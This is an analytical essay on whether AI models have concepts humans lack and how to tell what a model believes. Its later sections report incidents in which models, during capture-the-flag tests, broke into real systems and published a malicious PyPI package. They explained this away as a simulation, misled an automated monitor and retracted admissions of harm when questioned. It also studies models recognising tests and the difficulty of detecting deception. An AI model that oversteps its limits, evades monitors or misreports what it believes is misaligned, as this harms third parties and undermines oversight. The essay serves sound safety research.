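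If we allow contents that we can't express, we need a way to avoid finding them everywhere. In another of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Alex insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, Alex replies that rocks get their meaning in a different way, from the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever respond by comparing content to a recession. Creatures without money could still have a recession if their bartering slowed down, because a recession is a slowdown in economic activity, but they couldn't have one just by all needing haircuts. Similarly, an alien state has content only if it plays the sort of role that content plays, such as guiding actions that can then succeed or fail, and the position of the quartz crystals plays no such role.

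### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Davidson argued in 1974 that the idea of a conceptual scheme we could never translate makes no sense. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for dealing with the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Those who believe in radically different schemes say that a scheme either organises the world or fits our experience of it.
2. Organising requires things to organise. Nobody can organise a wardrobe without doing something with the shirts and shoes in it. If a language organises the same things as ours, we can begin to translate it.
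3. To fit all possible experience is just to be true. A radically different scheme would therefore be a language that is largely true but that we can't translate.
4. We have no grasp of what truth in a language amounts to apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth is that it should imply sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the German.

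Davidson argued separately against the idea of conceptual schemes that differ only in part. If a charitable interpreter still disagrees with a speaker, for example when he calls a ketch a yawl, she can attribute the disagreement to a different concept or to a different belief. Davidson thought that nothing would force her to attribute it to a different concept.

Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might see that a system classifies objects and acts on the classification, yet find that none of her own categories divides the objects in the same way. They also point out that Davidson's method needs a subject with beliefs, desires or rational actions, which an AI system may not have. This second reply is now somewhat weaker, because Smolin and Wilder found that a single degree of belief explains most of a capable model's decisions, which gives an interpreter some evidence to use.

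The first reply is better, though a defender of Davidson can say that the interpreter could always learn the new category from examples and then translate. Perhaps she could, but until she does, the system has a concept she lacks, and nothing guarantees that she can learn every such concept. In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine and so cannot understand Maxwell's equations. If one of them used Davidson's argument to show that nobody else could have concepts his group was unable to grasp, he would be wrong.

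Davidson's argument is more persuasive as a point about evidence. If we couldn't translate anything a system produced, it is hard to see what evidence could show that it had concepts. We aren't in that position with language models, which plainly keep track of cities, chess pieces and bugs in code. Because they have so much in common with us, partial differences are much easier to detect than Davidson suggested.

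### Bridging and integration

Cappelen and Dever propose two ways of dealing with content that we can't translate. One is bridging, which means pairing the alien content with a suitable content of our own. For example, a description of a painting captures part of what the painting shows and leaves out the rest. A pairing can also be useful when the two contents don't overlap at all. Some philosophers hold that moral statements express attitudes, much as "ouch" expresses pain, and describe nothing. Others think that moral statements describe the world. Neither side seems able to translate the other, but someone who hears "ouch" can treat it as the report "I am in pain" and respond sensibly.

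Matching a system's content to human content gets harder as the system becomes less like us. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what the content does for the system and choosing the human content that does the most similar job. We can test a match by using it to predict what the system will do. The predictions will fail wherever the difference between the two contents matters, and we can use those failures to learn how the contents differ.

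The other remedy is integration, in which we acquire the concept ourselves. Suppose a system's red light flashes in response to certain objects, and we call them "gloobish". If the word is just short for "has whatever feature makes the red light flash", we have learned nothing. Cappelen and Dever compare this to defining "iliadic" to mean whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, which doesn't help someone who knows no Greek understand the opening. We want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, as "elm" means elm even when the speaker relies on botanists to identify one.

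The worry that people may be unable to defer to a machine as they defer to a botanist seems exaggerated, at least for categories of things in the world. Deferring to a botanist partly means crediting her with knowledge, and a machine may not know anything in the relevant sense. But a student can learn to recognise a rock formation from a machine's examples without crediting it with knowledge, and if she can then sort new rocks as the machine does, she has very probably learned its category. Sorting new cases is also a practical test of whether a person has integrated the machine's concept.

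### A reporter that agrees with us

Both remedies need cases in which we can tell whether we have understood the system correctly, which is a problem if the system knows things that we don't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, works out what the security camera will show after any given action. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor's internal states might then contain the information that the diamond is gone, even though the video looks fine.

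The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can only train it on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and states it.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would conclude, and says that.

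The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and in those cases the owners have no correct answers to train on. Hiring better inspectors makes these cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

A direct translator is harder to learn if the predictor's concepts differ from ours. It is easy to learn if some state in the predictor stands for the diamond. But if the predictor represents the vault as a vast arrangement of atoms, or in terms of quantities that no physicist has thought of, picking out the diamond could take a lot of computation. Imitating a person might then be easier, and training would tend to produce the imitator. A correct translation might not always exist. If a thief replaced the diamond's atoms one at a time over a year, the predictor could represent each replacement accurately while our question about "the diamond" had no clear answer.

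A human simulator attributes our own opinions to the machine, as a careless use of the principle of charity would. Cappelen and Dever see a similar difficulty in giving instructions. An AI can't follow a rule against harming people unless it has the concept of harm, or one close enough to serve the same purpose. How serious these problems are depends on how much a model's concepts differ from ours.

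### Evidence that concepts converge

There is reason to expect a language model's concepts to overlap considerably with human ones. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has defended what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which most details of a system don't affect anything far away from it, and the few that do can be summarised briefly. For example, a flask of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but for most purposes outside the flask, only the gas's temperature, pressure and volume matter. If the structure of the world determines these summaries, many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, should arrive at them.

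*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that different networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality as they improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent the same items as similar, using pictures for the vision models and their captions for the language models. For each picture-caption pair, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 with roughly a thousand pictures. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 was a lot or a little.

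*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger and colleagues, found that some measures of similarity between networks rise with the networks' size for purely statistical reasons. After a correction for this effect, the similarity in overall structure largely disappeared, but the similarity in which items are neighbours remained. Other work has gone further with text alone. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), by Rishi Jha and colleagues, describes a kind of radical translation between machines, in which a system learns to convert one model's representations of texts into another's without any matched pairs to start from.

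All these experiments compare networks with each other, and networks may agree because they learned from the same human pictures and texts. The chess program AlphaZero is a better test, because it learned entirely by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. Having the same board, rules and aim as human players was apparently enough for AlphaZero to develop many of the same concepts.

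### Can people read the neurons?

A network's concepts might also be found in its individual neurons, each of which computes one number from its inputs. Researchers long believed that most neurons respond to several unrelated things, because networks have more concepts than neurons. Many therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Chalmers describes one that found 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Just under half seemed interpretable when Claude itself did the interpreting. The best-known feature became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but other bridges could activate it too, so its English label wasn't quite right.

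In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought. The standard example of a muddled neuron, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata describes it as a detector of V shapes. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it also responds to pool tables but not to a snail's shell. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

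A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds a single main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model, so much of the improvement seems to come from better tools. But the figures also depend on what counts as a single meaning, as Cammarata admits. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition too loose. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision in which the V-shape neuron still detects cats and cars.

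Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), had already found that neurons do as well as sparse autoencoders in keeping the number of active units small, and used neurons to trace how a model reaches an answer.

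A neuron can have a single job that people have no concept for. Researchers missed the V shape for years because they were thinking in terms of cats and cars. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron for the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive version. English has no word for this feeling, though most people will know it. Shone and Dunlap also used the Jacobian lens, which could easily miss a concept like this because it outputs only single words.

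The strictest test is to predict what a neuron does from an English description. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because even a rough description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's performance, and then filled in its activations with guesses based on the description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage.

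English describes these neurons well but imperfectly. The missing 27% may include distinctions we have no words for, or the guesses may have got the strength of the activations wrong. Nanda also worries, according to the Hindustan Times, that neurons might make sense one at a time and still combine into something nobody understands.

We also can't rely on a model to tell us about its unfamiliar concepts. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model can report only a small part of what it represents, and that much more processing happens automatically. According to thezvi's *No Space Like J-Space*, the model could put a concept into words when they inserted it into the reportable part, but it mostly couldn't describe states they inserted elsewhere. Unfamiliar concepts could therefore exist in the automatic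 part without ever affecting what the model says about itself.

### New chess concepts and new words

AlphaZero also provides the clearest evidence of concepts that people didn't have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts without knowing in advance what they would be. They searched for directions that separated AlphaZero's internal states for the lines of play it preferred from its states for worse ones. They kept a direction only if it was new (it featured more in AlphaZero's games than in human games) and teachable (another network could learn it from examples).

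They then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concept. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. This is integration much as Cappelen and Dever imagined it, since the players learned from examples without a definition.

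With only four players, some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the final stage. The grandmasters may also have picked up a rule of thumb that only partly matches AlphaZero's concept. The method also can't measure how many concepts are beyond human players, because Schut and colleagues threw out the ones that even another network couldn't learn. The study does show that a system can have concepts that the best human players lack, and that those players can later learn some of them.

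John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models should coin words for the concepts they don't yet share. To teach a model a new word, they add it to the vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it. They trained one new word to control the length of a model's answers and another to make its answers more varied. These are human concepts, so the experiments show that the technique works but not that it will reveal unfamiliar concepts.

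In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain in ordinary English the new words they had learned, then tested the explanations by using them in place of those words. Some explanations included English words that seem to a human reader unrelated to the behaviour the new word produces, but that produce it too. The study calls these machine-only synonyms.

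### Attributing a belief with no English word for it

Suppose developers train a bus company's language model to plan journeys by rewarding it whenever a passenger arrives on time. When someone asks the model whether two minutes is long enough to change buses, its answer is yes for some stops and no for others, with no obvious pattern. A researcher finds an internal state, G, that is active for the two-minute changes the model recommends. She calls these changes "gloobish", a word she borrows from Cappelen and Dever.

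She starts by looking for what activates G, altering one detail of a journey at a time. G is active for a two-minute change at the harbour but not at the central station. It switches off if she lengthens the change to ten minutes, and altering the fare has no effect. The company's records show that drivers at the harbour wait for the connecting bus, while those at the central station don't. "Gloobish" might therefore mean *a short change at particular stops*, or *a change that is too short on paper but works because the second driver waits*.

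G's role in training supports the second meaning, because relying on G got passengers home on time only when a driver waited, and the name of the stop was useful only as a sign that the driver would wait. A researcher can check this by telling the model that a new driver at the harbour never waits. If G switches off although the stop is the same, the model is using G to keep track of whether the driver will wait. If nobody tells the model about the new driver and G stays active, the model falsely believes that the driver will wait.

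G's effects show whether it works like a belief. When the researcher activates G for a change at the central station, the model recommends that change and suggests asking the first driver to phone ahead. When she adds that the passenger has a flight to catch, the model recommends an earlier bus, but G stays active. G combines with different goals to produce different advice, so it isn't just a signal to recommend the journey.

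She can report that the model believes the 10:40 change at the harbour is gloobish. If she had reported that the model believes there is enough time to change, she would have got the advice about the flight wrong. The longer phrase about the driver waiting is a much better translation, but it may not be exact. At one stop, a slow traffic light delays the second bus every evening, so short changes work there too. If G is active for those changes, the phrase is too narrow, and "gloobish" means something more like *the second bus reliably leaves late*. If G is active only on some evenings, and the training journeys never included a stop like this one, there may be no fact about whether the change is gloobish.

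## How can one tell whether a model believes it is being tested?

Whether an act is deceptive or reckless depends on what the agent believed about the situation. An actor who fires a real bullet on stage made a mistake if he believed the gun held blanks, but he was reckless if he noticed that the cartridges looked live and fired anyway. Developers face a similar question when they test AI models in invented situations. A model that believes it is in a test may behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

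In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four cases in which a model got into other organisations' systems during a test. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet within reach. Anthropic studied three of the cases in depth:

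- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and later got into a security company's database. In its reasoning it kept calling the internet a simulation.
- An unnamed research model broke into an outside system after its target had shut down. It had first spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real, and had decided that it was in a sealed replica.
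- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real, but took it to be part of the exercise.

When Anthropic first described these cases on July 30, it explained that the models had believed their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. It now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Partly because of the incidents, Anthropic has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

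### What the models said

If we go by assent, Mythos 5 believed that it was in a simulation. It called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" and treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted actors. At one point it remarked that something "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be okay, but that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. This reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

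Anthropic also cut off the session transcript at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, as many as 88% of the answers acknowledged a possible effect. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The model also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, compared with 13% otherwise). Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model held back its concerns when talking to people. But the model may have inferred from the word "private" that the questioner wanted a confession.

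When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. The model took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when challenged. Anthropic concludes that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. This conclusion is slightly hasty, because the model may have had no settled credence to report.

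In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to access the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover one. But the question was leading, and the model may have been working out the answer for the first time.

### Signs that the internet was real

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system by showing separate copies of the model each result from the session in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the session, Mythos 5 had clearly done so only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was trying to work out where it was. This comparison is Anthropic's clearest evidence that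 the models discounted the signs.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because the copies saw each result without the rest of the session. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we should ask what a sensible person would believe after the organisers had told her that she had no internet access. She would expect a good simulation to look real, so one genuine-looking result shouldn't change her mind much, but several together could. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.001 that the internet is real, and each independent sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten signs multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and bring her credence to about 0.51.

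It is very unlikely that anyone would build a perfect replica of the internet for an exercise, and the research model should have given this more weight. The signs themselves don't count against a perfect replica, because it would produce all the same ones.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the sessions, changing one piece of evidence at a time. The results are easiest to interpret for Opus 4.7, which acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read from the system. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. So Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it thought the company was real.

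Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. In replays from just before it committed to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays without evidence that the internet was real and about 88% with it. Yet it carried on in about 45% of replays either way. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

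Perhaps Mythos 5 didn't care whether the internet was real. Or the new evidence may have raised its credence, but not enough to change its decision. It may also have treated the simulation as settled for the purpose of acting, which would be acceptance rather than belief. Or it may have kept doing what it had been doing, like the rats that kept pressing a lever out of habit. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

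The charge of recklessness doesn't depend on which of these is right. A model that thinks there is a 10% chance of harming real people should stop, and Mythos 5 sometimes gave that figure itself. But to say it lied about its situation, we would have to show it believed the internet was real.

### Training on simulated websites

Many of the websites and applications that Claude models deal with in training are simulated. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards concluding that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If so, Mythos 5 relied on an assumption that was often correct in training but was wrong in its new setting. That would make it more likely that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation than that it was making a convenient excuse.

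In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no single cause, though some of the tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently.

An experiment with a different version of Mythos 5 provides better evidence. Anthropic trained this version on more tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. The extra training may have made the model less determined to finish its task, which would suggest that this determination had been distorting how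 it read the evidence. But the training could also have taught it to be more careful with evidence in general.

### Signs of unspoken doubt

Anthropic used two tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't stated. One, a natural language autoencoder, describes a model's activations in a paragraph of English. The model called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's description indicated that something was real. The other tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

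Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the word "real" is ambiguous. One description was that a real payment page had loaded, which might mean only that the page was working properly. In 4% of Mythos 5's reassuring answers to follow-up questions, the descriptions suggested that the model was rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it could safely continue, so the autoencoder may just have been describing the text.

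For the research model, the tools found no sign of an unspoken belief that its surroundings were real. That fits its behaviour, since it had at least investigated whether they were real and stopped when it recognised a real company. However, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point, so we shouldn't put much weight on its stopping in the original run.

### Measuring test recognition

Anthropic later rebuilt the exercise as an actual simulation to see what newer models would do. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only when they had expressed the belief that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how they would behave if they believed the harm was real.

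It is easier to measure how well models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Guessing would give an AUROC score of 0.5, and the models' scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records of models working as agents.

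A model could score well while calling nearly every record a test, including the real interactions, because AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks the records. In one part of the study, Li and colleagues had six models judge real sessions with AI agents, and on average the models called them tests about half the time. The answers also depended on the question. On two sets of tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Asking can also suggest the idea of a test, so the study measures whether models can recognise one when asked, but not whether they would consider it unprompted.

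Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked at what six openly available models represent without being asked. A linear probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to a set of test prompts gave no sign that it had recognised a test. The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention testing, with correlations below 0.19. Changing the activations along the probe's direction made models talk about testing more, so the direction has some connection with what they say. But a model can represent the difference between a test and a real request without concluding anything from it.

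Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Li and colleagues cite one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. When Anthropic counted individual turns, it found signs of suspicion only internally in 6.5%, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Most of the suspicion it detected was therefore unspoken. But the model expressed suspicion in the text in 1.1% of turns, and the internal method clearly detected it in only 0.3%, so the method missed most of the cases that could be checked by reading.

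Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published in June 2026, also describes the model's awareness of tests and grading as significant and not always put into words. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness of testing in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort. These percentages aren't comparable, because some count turns and others count whole transcripts or samples. They may also measure different beliefs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", which includes reasoning about how an answer will earn a reward. A model could do that without thinking that the situation is invented.

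### Why deception is hard to label

Researchers who want to build a lie detector for AI need examples they know to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have such examples. Smith et al. define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. To recognise it, an observer has to know what the deceiver believes and wants.

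Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. An observer can check whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. An animal's main drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating) are also well known, so an observer can often work out what it believes from what it does.

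Observers are unsure about both a language model's beliefs and its desires. Training reduces a model's prediction error, but Smith and colleagues doubt that a model wants to reduce it, just as animals don't think about spreading their genes. Models that only converse also lack a clear line between speaking and acting. The best evidence that a person is lying is often that she acts against what she has said. If a chatbot contradicts itself, the observer has no action to help decide which statement it believes.

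A model's beliefs may also change with the prompt. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and added descriptions of its own posture and expression as if it were writing a story. When asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. If it took the scene for fiction, it was acting rather than lying. By contrast, when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed its belief, in which case its false answers were honest.

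One answer to this argument is to find out what a model wants by changing what it can do. When Anthropic replayed the research model's session with a penalty-free way to end the task, the model always ended it within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, tried eight times to give up. So neither model was pursuing the flag unconditionally, and an observer can use that fact to work out what the models believed. Researchers can also state the gains and losses of each choice, as Smolin and Wilder did, but they then have to assume that the model cares about those gains and losses.

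Smith and colleagues are hopeful about studying agents, whose actions can contradict what they say. Those actions should help reveal many beliefs, such as where an agent thinks a bug is. They help less in showing whether an agent believes it is being tested, because an agent that believes this may not think its actions have real consequences, and could see attacking a company as more like taking a piece in chess.

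Another of their proposals tests a lie detector without anyone needing to know which statements are lies. Two equally good players play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is probably useful. But it could succeed just by learning which roles give a player a reason to lie, so they recommend testing it on other games as well.
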